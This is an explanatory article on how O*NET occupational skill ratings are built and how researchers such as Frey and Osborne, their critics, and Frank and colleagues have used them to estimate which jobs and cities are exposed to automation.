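# O*NET skill profiles as predictors of automation exposure

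## How O*NET turns an occupation into a profile

The Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, is a free online database in which the US Department of Labor describes what each occupation requires. It covers about 900 occupations, from chief executives to animal control workers, and rates them all on the same long list of items, such as how much mathematics the work involves or how steady a hand it needs. Each item is called an O*NET element, and an occupation's list of ratings is its skill profile. The department built the database mainly for career counsellors, job centres and employers, but since 2013 researchers have also used it to estimate which jobs computers, robots and AI could take over. They reason that if machines are good at some elements and poor at others, an occupation's profile should indicate how much of its work a machine could do. How far that reasoning holds depends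 partly on what the ratings measure and who supplies them.

### From a printed dictionary to a database

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Department of Labor first published in the late 1930s to help employment offices match job-seekers to vacancies. Trained analysts visited workplaces, watched people work and interviewed them. The last revision, in 1991, described more than 12,000 job titles. Site visits on that scale were slow and expensive, and the compilers carried over most ratings in the 1977 edition from earlier ones, often without checking them thoroughly. Factory jobs were also overrepresented. *A Database for a Changing Economy* (National Research Council, 2010) notes another complaint, that the dictionary lacked a common language for describing different jobs because analysts wrote task descriptions specific to each occupation.

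An advisory panel set up in 1990 recommended replacing site visits with standardised surveys of workers, and the old dictionary's 12,000 titles with fewer than 1,000 broad occupations. The first public edition of O*NET appeared in 1998, but it still used data from the dictionary, which staff had recoded to fit the new elements. Collection of new data began in 2001, and the department did not release a version made up entirely of new ratings until June 2008. Studies that use earlier releases therefore rely partly on much older observations. Federal regulations still cite the dictionary 23 times, including in rules on disability and immigration, according to O*NET (2024).

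### Who supplies the ratings

Workers in an occupation answer questionnaires about its knowledge requirements, activities, conditions and tasks. O*NET staff sample workplaces likely to employ these workers, and employers who agree to take part pass the questionnaires to randomly selected employees. Each employee answers only some of the questionnaires, to limit the burden. For some occupations, experts answer instead. O*NET has relied more on these experts and sampled more workplaces to offset falling response rates.

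Skill and ability ratings come instead from occupational analysts, eight per occupation, who work from written descriptions of the job. O*NET publishes the average of their ratings. Workers rated skills until 2008, so a change in a skill rating across that date may reflect the change of rater rather than a change in the work. According to the National Center for O*NET Development's *Data Dictionary* (2026), each rating carries a label identifying its source as an analyst, an incumbent (a worker in the job) or an occupational expert, along with the number of raters and a standard error.

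O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) describes a December 2025 release in which a hybrid of AI and expert judgement produced the ratings of work styles (personal traits that matter in a job) for 891 occupations. Anyone who uses O*NET to predict the effects of AI has reason to check which ratings AI helped to produce.

### The parts of a profile

The table gives the parts that automation studies use most, with counts from release 30.3 of May 2026.

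| Part | Number | Examples | Usual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 elements | Writing, negotiation, repairing | Analysts |
| Abilities | 52 elements | Oral comprehension, manual dexterity | Analysts |
| Knowledge | 33 elements | Transportation, law and government | Workers or experts |
| Work activities | 41 elements | Getting information, assisting and caring for others | Workers or experts |
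| Work context | 57 elements | Cramped work space, contact with others | Workers or experts |
| Tasks | 18,796 statements | Specific to each occupation | Workers or experts |

O*NET gives each occupation two ratings on each of 161 elements, which cover skills, abilities, knowledge and work activities. The abilities file, for instance, has 92,976 rows (52 abilities × 2 ratings × 894 occupations). Work context uses its own scales, many of which measure how often a worker encounters a condition. O*NET plans to expand work context from 57 elements to 81, adding remote work, screen exposure and electronic performance monitoring.

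Each task statement, by contrast, belongs to only one occupation. Workers judge whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. A task counts as core if at least 67 per cent of workers call it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more out of 5. To make tasks comparable across occupations, O*NET links them to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which belong to the 41 general activities in the table.

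Researchers often write "O*NET skills" when they mean some mixture of all these parts. O*NET classifies manual dexterity, which appears in many automation studies, as an ability. It doesn't count knowledge of transportation or caring for others as skills either. A group studying automation in American cities pooled elements from across the database and clustered them into ten skill categories of its own. O*NET's official list has only 35 skills, which it long divided into ten basic skills, used for learning, and 25 cross-functional skills, used for work that recurs across many jobs.

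| Official group | Skills |
|---|---|
| Basic | Reading comprehension, active listening, writing, speaking, mathematics, science, critical thinking, active learning, learning strategies, monitoring |
| Cross-functional: social | Social perceptiveness, coordination, persuasion, negotiation, instructing, service orientation |
| Cross-functional: problem solving | Complex problem solving |
| Cross-functional: technical | Operations analysis, technology design, equipment selection, installation, programming, quality control analysis, operations monitoring, operation and control, equipment maintenance, troubleshooting, repairing |
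| Cross-functional: systems | Systems analysis, systems evaluation, judgement and decision making |
| Cross-functional: resource management | Management of time, financial resources, material resources and personnel |

In May 2026 O*NET renamed the basic skills "essential" and the cross-functional skills "transferable". Nearly all the research on automation predates the change and uses the older names.

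### Importance and level

An importance rating records how much an element matters to doing the job, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). A level rating records how much of the element the job demands, from 0 to 7. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* illustrates the difference with speaking. It is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the level rating is 70 for lawyers and 54 for paralegals.

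Raters place a job on the level scale by comparing it with examples, which O*NET calls anchors. For manual dexterity, O*NET puts screwing in a light bulb at 1, packing oranges into crates at speed at 4, and open-heart surgery at 7. Every element has its own anchors, so equal numbers on two elements do not mean equal difficulty. A 4 in speaking, for example, is interviewing applicants about their work history. Nobody designed the anchors with machines in mind, so going from 1 to 4 may add much more difficulty for a robot than for a person, or much less.

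If at least six of the eight analysts rate a skill or ability "not important" for an occupation, O*NET flags its level as not relevant. O*NET separately flags level ratings on which the analysts disagreed too widely, meaning those with a standard error above 0.51.

### A worked example

Financial quantitative analysts, who build mathematical models for banks and investment firms, make a useful contrast with farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers. O*NET published skill ratings for the analysts in one rating cycle and O*NET published those for the farmers in the next. Since the importance scale starts at 1, an unimportant skill would still add something to a total. The first step is therefore to rescale each rating so that it runs from 0 to 1:

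rescaled importance = (importance − 1) / 4

Mathematics has an importance of 4.38 for the quantitative analysts, which becomes 3.38 / 4, or about 0.85. The next step is to divide by the sum of the rescaled ratings for all 35 skills in that occupation:

share of profile = rescaled importance / sum of all rescaled importances

The sum is 14.80 for the analysts and 17.19 for the farmers, so mathematics makes up 5.7 per cent of the analysts' profile and 2.7 per cent of the farmers'. If all 35 skills mattered equally, each would make up 2.9 per cent.

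| Skill | Analysts: importance | Rescaled | Share | Farmers: importance | Rescaled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.38 | 0.85 | 5.7% | 2.88 | 0.47 | 2.7% |
| Critical thinking | 4.13 | 0.78 | 5.3% | 3.88 | 0.72 | 4.2% |
| Active listening | 3.75 | 0.69 | 4.6% | 3.88 | 0.72 | 4.2% |
| Programming | 2.63 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 1.88 | 0.22 | 1.3% |
| Operations monitoring | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.7% | 3.13 | 0.53 | 3.1% |
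| Repairing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 2.38 | 0.35 | 2.0% |

The eleven technical skills together account for about 9 per cent of the analysts' profile and 21 per cent of the farmers', which is the kind of difference an automation study looks for. Active listening is slightly more important for farmers but has a larger share of the analysts' profile. This is a side effect of the method, because the farmers' profile spreads over more skills. A share describes the make-up of a job and depends on which elements the researcher includes in the sum. Adding the 52 abilities, many of them physical, would change every figure in the share columns.

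Level ratings widen some of the gaps. Mathematics has a level of 5.00 for the analysts and 3.00 for the farmers. All eight raters gave the analysts a 5, but their ratings of the farmers had a standard error of 0.50, just short of O*NET's threshold for a warning. Farming covers many kinds of business, so the raters may have disagreed partly because they had different farmers in mind.

### Exposure, automation and job loss

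A profile has no information about machines, so researchers studying automation add a judgement or measurement of what some technology can do. The result is usually an exposure score, which rates the degree to which a technology could do or assist with an occupation's work. Automation happens later, if at all, when an employer hands work over to a machine. Job loss is a further event, in which people lose their positions or employers need fewer workers.

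If software becomes able to write most of the code in a quantitative analyst's models, the occupation is highly exposed. A bank may still decide not to use the software because of cost, regulation or distrust of the results. If the bank does use it, the analysts may build more models in the same hours, and the bank may keep all its analysts or even hire more because each model is cheaper to build. It may also dismiss half the team. The exposure score is the same in each case. Workers can also lose their jobs without any exposure, as when a drought closes a farm. A high score is therefore not a forecast of unemployment, and employment data are needed to determine whether exposed workers fare worse.

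### Correlation and R-squared

Most of the evidence on skill profiles consists of correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if occupations that rate high on mathematics tend to have high exposure scores, negative if they tend to have low ones, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. With a single predictor and a straight line, it equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.6 gives an R-squared of 0.36 and leaves 64 per cent of the variation unexplained. Neither number establishes causation or measures the size of an effect. R-squared also rises as a researcher adds predictors, even useless ones, so with 161 elements and about 900 occupations a good fit may be partly luck. A fairer test is to predict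 exposure for occupations that were not used to fit the model.

O*NET elements also overlap. In the analysts' ratings that O*NET publishes, technology design and programming have the same importance for chief executives (1.75), for general and operations managers (1.50) and for purchasing managers (1.88). If one of two such skills correlates with high exposure, the other very probably will too, so it is hard to tell from the data which one matters.

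### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), published before O*NET was complete, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out a theory of which work computers would take over. Computers at the time followed instructions that a programmer had written in advance, so they could replace people in routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules, whether cognitive (bookkeeping) or manual (repetitive assembly). Non-routine tasks were those whose rules nobody could write in full. In non-routine cognitive work, such as legal writing or managing people, the economists expected computers to make workers more productive. In non-routine manual work, such as cleaning or driving a truck, they expected computers to have little effect.

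They tested the theory with five ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They measured non-routine cognitive work by mathematical requirements and responsibility for planning and directing others, and routine cognitive work by the need to meet set limits and standards. They used finger dexterity as a measure of routine manual work, and coordination of eye, hand and foot as a measure of non-routine manual work. Between 1960 and 1998, industries that were quicker to adopt computers shifted away from routine tasks and towards non-routine cognitive ones, as the theory predicted.

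Some later studies of automation keep this division. Others reject it because machine learning systems learn patterns from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules, and so may be able to do non-routine tasks. The choice of measures is just as disputed. Autor, Levy and Murnane treated finger dexterity as a sign of work that computers could replace, but another study ten years later treated it as a sign of work that they could not.

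## Frey and Osborne: nine O*NET variables and the probability of computerisation

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) listed nine job requirements, including finger dexterity, that they expected to be hard to automate. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist and Michael Osborne a machine learning researcher, both at the University of Oxford. They used O*NET's ratings of the nine requirements to estimate, for each of 702 American occupations, the probability that computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job, which they called the probability of computerisation. They concluded that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk. By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique by two economists at the University of Melbourne. Researchers applied the probabilities to countries from Finland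 to South Africa, and one group averaged them over the jobs in each American city.

Frey and Osborne disagreed with the division between routine and non-routine work. Truck driving and legal writing both counted as non-routine, but Google had already built driverless cars, and computers were taking over some of the work of paralegals. Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task unless an unsolved engineering problem stood in the way. They named three such problems, which they called bottlenecks, and looked for O*NET elements that would show how much each occupation involved them.

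### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

O*NET does not rate how easily a machine could do a job, so Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand. They worked with a group of machine learning researchers and drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They gave an occupation a 1 if, given plenty of data, someone could specify all of its tasks well enough for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them, and a 0 if not. They allowed for employers simplifying some tasks first. They based the labels on O*NET's job descriptions and task statements, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

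Thirty-seven occupations received a 1, including cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers, paralegals, loan officers and accountants. The other 33 received a 0, including surgeons, lawyers, chief executives, plumbers, waiters and housekeeping cleaners.

### The bottleneck variables

| Bottleneck | O*NET elements | Why machines found it hard in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions | Robots struggled to identify objects in clutter, handle irregular shapes and recover from mistakes such as dropping something |
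| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts | Programs could produce novelty, but nobody could state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to encode it |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others | Programs could not reliably recognise emotion as it happened, and lacked the common sense that people bring to a conversation |

Only three of the nine variables (social perceptiveness, negotiation and persuasion) are skills in O*NET's own classification. The others come from its lists of abilities, knowledge, work activities and work context. For eight of them, Frey and Osborne used the level rating, because its anchors describe how demanding the work is. Cramped work space has no level rating, so they used the rating of how often workers encounter it.

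Coelli and Borland count 246 job characteristics that Frey and Osborne could have used, and find no detailed justification for the nine they chose. Complex problem solving, writing or visualisation might have represented creative intelligence equally well. The choice matters because the classifier would give two occupations with the same nine ratings the same probability, however much they differed in mathematics or programming.

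### From labels to probabilities

The next step was to find a pattern connecting the nine ratings to the labels and extend it to the occupations that nobody had labelled. Each occupation has a hidden score, *f*, which stands for how automatable it is and can be any positive or negative number. A logistic formula converts the score into a probability:

P(computerisable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. Because the curve flattens at both ends, raising *f* from 0 to 1 changes the probability far more than raising it from 4 to 5.

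The simplest way to obtain *f* is logistic regression, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. An extra point of negotiation then changes *f* by the same amount in every job. Frey and Osborne also tried a more flexible method, the Gaussian process classifier, which has no fixed weights. It starts from the assumption that occupations with similar ratings probably have similar scores. A covariance function defines "similar", and the version they chose has the standard form

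k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are the ratings of two occupations and d is the distance between them. The constant s sets how widely scores can vary, and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between scores falls with distance. If two occupations have identical ratings, d is 0, k is at its maximum, and their scores are as strongly correlated as the formula allows. As d grows, k falls towards 0 and the label of one occupation provides less information about the other.

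An unlabelled occupation gets its score mainly from the labelled occupations most similar to it. If it resembles none of the 70 labelled occupations, its score stays close to 0 and its probability close to 0.5. The method can also capture combined effects of ratings, such as when one rating matters only if another is high.

Frey and Osborne treated their labels as possibly mistaken, so they ran all 702 occupations through the classifier, including the 70 labelled ones. Some of the 70 received probabilities on the opposite side of 0.5 from their labels. Hunters and trappers were labelled 0 but received 0.77, while surveyors were labelled 1 but received 0.38. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) give waiters as a case where the algorithm corrected the experts. The experts had judged the job safe, the algorithm disagreed, and Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters,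 later opened. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can do without waiters, but one chain is weak evidence about an occupation that covers every kind of restaurant, and there is no outside evidence for most of the other disagreements.

### What the fit measures

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

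| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process, exponentiated quadratic (the version above) | 0.894 |
| Gaussian process, rational quadratic | 0.893 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |

The chosen model thus ranked about 89 of every 100 such pairs in agreement with the researchers' own labels, against 83 for logistic regression. Haphazard labels would have produced an AUC near 0.5, so the test shows that the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings. But if the researchers had consistently overestimated what computers could do in offices, a classifier that learned the same mistake would still have scored well, so the test can't establish that the labels were right. The 70 labelled occupations were also the ones that the labellers found clearest, so the other 632 are probably harder to classify than the AUC suggests.

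### The 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne called a probability of computerisation above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 per cent of 2010 employment, medium-risk ones for 19 per cent and low-risk ones for 33 per cent. Most transport, office and production workers were in the high-risk group, along with many in sales and services. Management, education, healthcare, engineering and the arts were mostly low-risk. Pay and education levels fell as the probability rose.

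Frey and Osborne count occupations in bands, so a small difference in probability can move a whole occupation from one band to another. Drivers of heavy trucks, at 0.79, count towards the 47 per cent, but drivers of light trucks, at 0.69, do not. Nothing in the method favours the 0.7 cut-off over the alternatives. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share using employment figures that leave out the self-employed, and got 48 per cent at a cut-off of 0.7, 64 per cent at 0.5 and 31 per cent at 0.9.

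Frey and Osborne gave no date for computerisation beyond "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would depend partly on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. In 2018 they went further and wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction", but Frey later called it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there" in the New Statesman. Readers could also take the original study as a forecast, because it described the probability scale as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation in the high-risk occupations, then a plateau, then a second wave once engineers had solved the problems of creativity and social intelligence.

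The plateau occurs because few jobs have middling probabilities. Coelli and Borland attribute that gap to the method, since a logistic formula fitted to roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros tends to push predictions towards zero or one. Osborne and Frey had defended the gap a year earlier as a sign of justified confidence, because the model predicted most of the hidden labels correctly. Even if that confidence is justified, it concerns whether a job can be automated and is little guide to when that will happen.

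### Why dexterity rises with risk

The next table gives the average rating in each risk group, on a scale of 0 to 100. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary among occupations in the group.

| Variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 ± 6.5 | 35 ± 12 | 32 ± 5.6 |
| Fine arts | 12 ± 20 | 3.5 ± 12 | 1.3 ± 5.5 |
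| Social perceptiveness | 51 ± 7.9 | 41 ± 7.4 | 37 ± 5.5 |
| Negotiation | 44 ± 7.6 | 33 ± 9.3 | 30 ± 8.9 |
| Persuasion | 48 ± 7.1 | 35 ± 9.8 | 32 ± 7.8 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 48 ± 20 | 41 ± 17 | 34 ± 10 |
| Cramped work space | 19 ± 15 | 37 ± 26 | 31 ± 20 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 ± 10 | 39 ± 10 | 40 ± 10 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 ± 18 | 34 ± 15 | 36 ± 14 |

Originality falls from 51 in low-risk jobs to 32 in high-risk ones, as one would expect of an ability that machines lack. Manual dexterity rises from 22 to 36, the opposite of what one would expect if dexterity were a barrier to automation.

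Both can be true because the table compares whole jobs, which differ in many ways. Jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less originality and persuasion. A sewing machine operator uses far more manual dexterity than a lawyer, but scores low on originality and persuasion, which protect the lawyer. Dexterity may make the operator's risk lower than that of an otherwise identical job that needs less of it, yet still leave it well above the lawyer's. Originality also separates the groups much more sharply than manual dexterity does. The 19-point gap in originality is about three times the standard deviation within either group, while the 14-point gap in manual dexterity is no larger than the standard deviation.

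Coelli and Borland provide a partial test by fitting an ordinary logistic regression to the 70 labels with all nine variables together, so that each coefficient compares jobs with equal ratings on the other eight. Manual dexterity had a coefficient of −1.78, with a standard error of 0.59, which means that one more point on O*NET's seven-point level scale multiplies the odds of an "automatable" label by exp(−1.78), or about 0.17. Cramped work space also had a negative coefficient, so both variables behave as barriers to computerisation in this comparison.

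Finger dexterity and negotiation had positive coefficients (+2.36 and +4.64), although both are supposed to protect a job. Such estimates are fragile with nine overlapping variables and only 70 occupations, and Coelli and Borland warn that the overlap probably affects them. They lean towards a different explanation, that the labels were faulty. None of the three physical variables had a clear relationship with the labels when taken singly, so the labellers may have given physical difficulty too little weight. When the classifier extended their judgements to hundreds of manual jobs, the relationship became clearly positive.

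Frey and Osborne inferred from the high physical ratings of medium-risk jobs, such as installation and repair, that automating these jobs would depend on gradual progress in robotics. The ratings for cramped work space fit this interpretation better than those for manual dexterity, because cramped work space peaks in the medium-risk group, while manual dexterity is slightly higher in the high-risk group.

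### When tasks vary within an occupation

The best-known alternative to the 47 per cent estimate is 9 per cent, from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016). They objected that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. They used PIAAC, an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. For American workers, they estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education, income, sex and firm size, then used that relationship to calculate a new probability for each worker. Nine per cent of American workers had a probability of automation of 70 per cent or more.

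The Oxford study gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent probability of computerisation, but only 24 per cent of them can do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the figures are 92 per cent and 4 per cent. Arntz and colleagues conclude that even jobs rated high-risk usually contain something hard to automate. But face-to-face contact may be a weaker obstacle than they suppose, since cashiers also deal with customers in person and shops have replaced many of them with self-service tills.

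Osborne and Frey replied by objecting to the use of personal characteristics, which implies that a taxi driver with a doctorate is safer from a driverless car than a colleague without one. They doubted that the work of truck drivers or cashiers varies enough between employers to explain such a large gap. They also argued that where tasks do vary, employers can reorganise the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers' jobs in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries still ended up with tractors. They made a similar case against a later OECD study, which left out the personal characteristics and arrived at 14 per cent. They pointed out that its median job still had a 48 per cent probability of automation, so the disagreement is largely about how many jobs exceed a high cut-off.

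Coelli and Borland criticise the Oxford study, but they judge that variation within occupations is not the main reason the 9 per cent estimate is so much lower. The survey data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, too coarse to separate safe occupations from risky ones in the same group. Predictions from an imperfect regression also cluster closer to the average than the values they were fitted to, so fewer of them pass 70 per cent, whatever workers actually do. Jobs with the same title do differ, but the 9 per cent estimate is a poor measure of how much that matters. It is also not independent evidence about what machines can do, since it starts from the same 70 labels.

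### The labels and employment after 2013

Coelli and Borland mainly criticise those labels. Accountants and auditors received a 1, meaning computers could do every part of the job, but O*NET's 17 tasks for the occupation include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to management. The labellers were also told to assume that data would be available, which leaves out the work of finding it. Of the 13 professional, managerial and technical occupations that got a 1, 12 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information". Frey and Osborne also did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions, so nobody else can repeat the exercise.

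The second half of the critique tests predictive validity by comparing the probabilities with changes in employment in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. On average, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0. The difference was statistically significant, but the probabilities explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth. Employment in the high-risk occupations still grew by about 7.4 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for the rest. The number of personal care aides, an occupation with a probability of 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

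Coelli and Borland then added the older classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual. The difference associated with the Oxford scores fell from 6.6 to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The older categories alone explained 8.2 per cent of the variation, and adding the scores raised that only to 8.4 per cent. The two measures overlap heavily. On the Oxford scale, 81 per cent of employment in routine cognitive work was high-risk, compared with 12 per cent in non-routine cognitive work.

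Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, and Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast total employment. The result does count against their argument that the older division had become inadequate and needed replacing, since the older division did better over these years. The labels may also have overstated the risk to physical work. Employment grew about 6 points less in the third of jobs with the lowest physical demands than in the middle third, although the most physical third did no better than the middle.

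*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, extends the comparison to 2019–24. Employment was weaker in high- and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, and wages rose in all three groups. The direction of the employment difference again agrees with the scores, but the pandemic fell in the middle of the period and hit many of the same low-paid service jobs for reasons unrelated to automation.

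### A check against reported automation

Employment is an indirect test of automation, because a job can become more automated while its workforce grows. In *Predicting Job Automation* (2024), Sampson used a more direct measure from O*NET: workers' ratings of how automated their jobs are, on a scale from 1 to 5. He compared the ratings in a 2011 release with those in a 2023 release for 397 occupations with recent data. The table gives the R-squared for each predictor.

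| Predictor | Automation level in 2023 | Change, 2011 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of computerisation | 0.105 | 0.000 |
| Automation level in 2011 | 0.459 | 0.271 |
| Both together | 0.477 | 0.296 |

The Oxford scores explain about a tenth of the differences in automation between jobs in 2023. Assuming that automated jobs would stay automated explains more than four times as much. On their own, the scores explain none of the change in automation, which is what a forecast should capture. But among jobs that started at the same level of automation, those with a higher probability of computerisation tended to have a somewhat larger rise in reported automation.

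This result gives the Oxford scores little support, but it does not strongly refute them, because the measure of automation used to test them has odd properties. Reported automation fell in 61 per cent of the occupations, even though computers became more capable over the period. Sampson suggests that workers may have stopped thinking of familiar software as automation, and that the most automated jobs may have disappeared, leaving nobody to fill in the survey. Reported automation tended to rise most in the jobs that were least automated in 2011. He offers technological explanations, but random error would produce the same pattern. With an average of about 32 respondents per occupation, some 2011 scores will have been too low by chance and will have risen at the next survey.

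### The three bottlenecks in 2026

Ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne reassessed each bottleneck in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. By then, chatbots could write essays and pass professional exams. They concluded that the bottlenecks had narrowed but would continue to limit automation without major breakthroughs. In July 2026, Broady and colleagues went further, saying that technical advances had narrowed or eliminated many of the limitations.

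The evidence is most mixed for perception and manipulation. Broady and colleagues describe a humanoid robot, Atlas, that walks, grasps and recovers after dropping an object, all under a single model without separate training for each task. Recovering from a dropped object was one of the obstacles named in 2013. Another robot plays badminton, adjusting as the shuttlecock flies. These are demonstrations, however, and the original worry was whether robots could reliably handle thousands of small variations on a task in a working day. Frey and Osborne added that a fatal crash, unlike a bad paragraph, can't be undone, so they expected robots to spread first in warehouses and other places that engineers can simplify. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their own labels, which had marked taxi and bus drivers as fully automatable in 2013.

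Frey and Osborne's 2013 case for treating social intelligence as a barrier to automation rested partly on chatbots that could not pass for human in a text conversation, and that evidence is long out of date. Broady and colleagues cite research in which AI systems matched or exceeded people at reading and responding to emotional cues. Frey and Osborne now think that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too, while relationships that depend on meeting in person remain human. The four O*NET variables for social intelligence do not capture this distinction. Negotiation, for instance, has a single rating, whether it happens in writing or in person.

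The study's low scores for creative work look least accurate now. It gave writers a 0.038 probability of computerisation and application developers 0.042, placing both among the safest occupations on its list. According to Broady and colleagues, Spotify has announced that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code and mainly review what AI produces. They also cite an experiment in which people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne conceded that AI could recombine existing ideas but thought it incapable of conceptual leaps. They expected it to write sequels, and did not expect larger models of the same kind to make much difference. INET Oxford's profile *Carl Benedikt Frey* still lists "genuinely original creativity" as a human advantage.

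### Mathematicians

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of computerisation, the same as farmers and floral designers. They attributed the low scores of scientists and engineers to the creative intelligence their work requires, and used mathematicians as the example, quoting O*NET tasks such as developing new principles and extending mathematical knowledge. AI systems have since proved major open theorems, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

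A machine's proof of a theorem that had defeated mathematicians is strong evidence against using originality as a bottleneck variable. Such a proof is original by any ordinary standard, so a high originality rating no longer identifies work that machines can't do. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to machine creativity was stating what counts as valuable. This may explain why machines succeeded in mathematics, where part of that value is unusually easy to state because a proof is either valid or not. O*NET's originality element covers "unusual or clever ideas" of every kind. It rates a proof, which others can check step by step, on the same scale as a dress design, whose merit is a matter of taste and fashion, so a classifier given only the rating can't distinguish between them.

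The proofs are much weaker evidence about mathematicians' jobs. The probability of 0.047 is for automating the entire occupation, and under the labelling rule a single task that a machine could not do would be enough for a 0. Proving theorems is central to research mathematics, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, explain results and, in many posts, work on an employer's practical problems. An AI system that proves theorems might replace some mathematicians, or it might let each of them attempt more. The second outcome is closer to what Frey and Osborne expected. They predicted that computers would complement creative scientists, though they allowed that full substitution was possible in the long run. The outcome depends on what universities and companies choose to pay for, and only data on hiring and pay can show which it is.

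## Ten skill categories and expected job impact in American cities

Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single probability of automation for the whole country, but the mix of jobs varies between cities such as San Jose, which has many software developers, and Las Vegas, which has many casino workers. Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, combined the probabilities with employment figures for 380 American cities to estimate where automation would change the most work. They also sorted about 230 O*NET elements into ten skill categories and correlated each category with the estimates. Cities rich in analytical and managerial skills had the lowest estimated impact, and cities that rely on physical work had the highest. Part of this pattern follows from how they calculated the estimates, so it is weaker evidence about automation than it appears.

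### Averaging probabilities over a city's jobs

A city's expected job impact is the average probability of computerisation across its jobs:

E(m) = Σ p(j) × share(m, j)

Here p(j) is Frey and Osborne's probability for occupation j, share(m, j) is the fraction of workers in city m in that occupation, and the sum runs over all occupations. The shares come from 2014 Bureau of Labor Statistics data on about 700 occupations.

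The next table works through the formula for two invented cities with three occupations each. The probabilities are invented too.

| Occupation | Probability | Small city: share | Product | Large city: share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 0.95 | 50% | 0.475 | 30% | 0.285 |
| Nurses | 0.01 | 40% | 0.004 | 20% | 0.002 |
| Software developers | 0.05 | 10% | 0.005 | 50% | 0.025 |
| **Expected job impact** | | | **0.484** | | **0.312** |

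If the probabilities are right, machines could on average do about 48 per cent of the jobs in the small city and 31 per cent of those in the large one. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent is not comparable with these figures because it is the share of jobs with an automation probability above 0.7. By that measure, the figure would be 50 per cent for the small city and 30 per cent for the large one.

The gap between the cities is 0.172, and a second formula divides it among the occupations:

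contribution of j = (p(j) − E(large)) × (share(small, j) − share(large, j))

Subtracting the large city's average from each probability makes the sign of each occupation's contribution show whether that occupation widens or narrows the gap. The total stays the same because the differences in shares add up to zero. Cashiers are riskier than the large city's average and more common in the small city, so they widen the gap by 0.638 × 0.20, or about 0.128. Developers are safer than average and less common in the small city, so they widen it by another 0.105. Nurses are also safer than average but more common in the small city, so they narrow it by 0.060.

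Frank and colleagues found the same three effects in the real data. Cashiers widened the gap between small and large cities more than any other occupation. Software developers also widened it, while elementary school teachers, who are relatively safe and more common in small cities, narrowed it. Overall, safe occupations accounted for more of the gap than risky ones.

### Large and small cities

The 50 largest cities together had an expected job impact of 60 per cent, and the 50 smallest had 65 per cent. Across all 380 cities, the correlation between impact and the logarithm of total employment was −0.53. On the fitted line, a city with ten times as many jobs scores about 3.2 percentage points lower, but size explains only 28 per cent of the variation between cities. *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (Frank, Sun and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, ranks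 every city. San Jose had the lowest expected impact, at 51 per cent, and Mayagüez, in Puerto Rico, had the highest, at 73 per cent. Small university towns such as Ithaca (56) and Corvallis (57) scored much lower than Las Vegas (68), which is many times their size.

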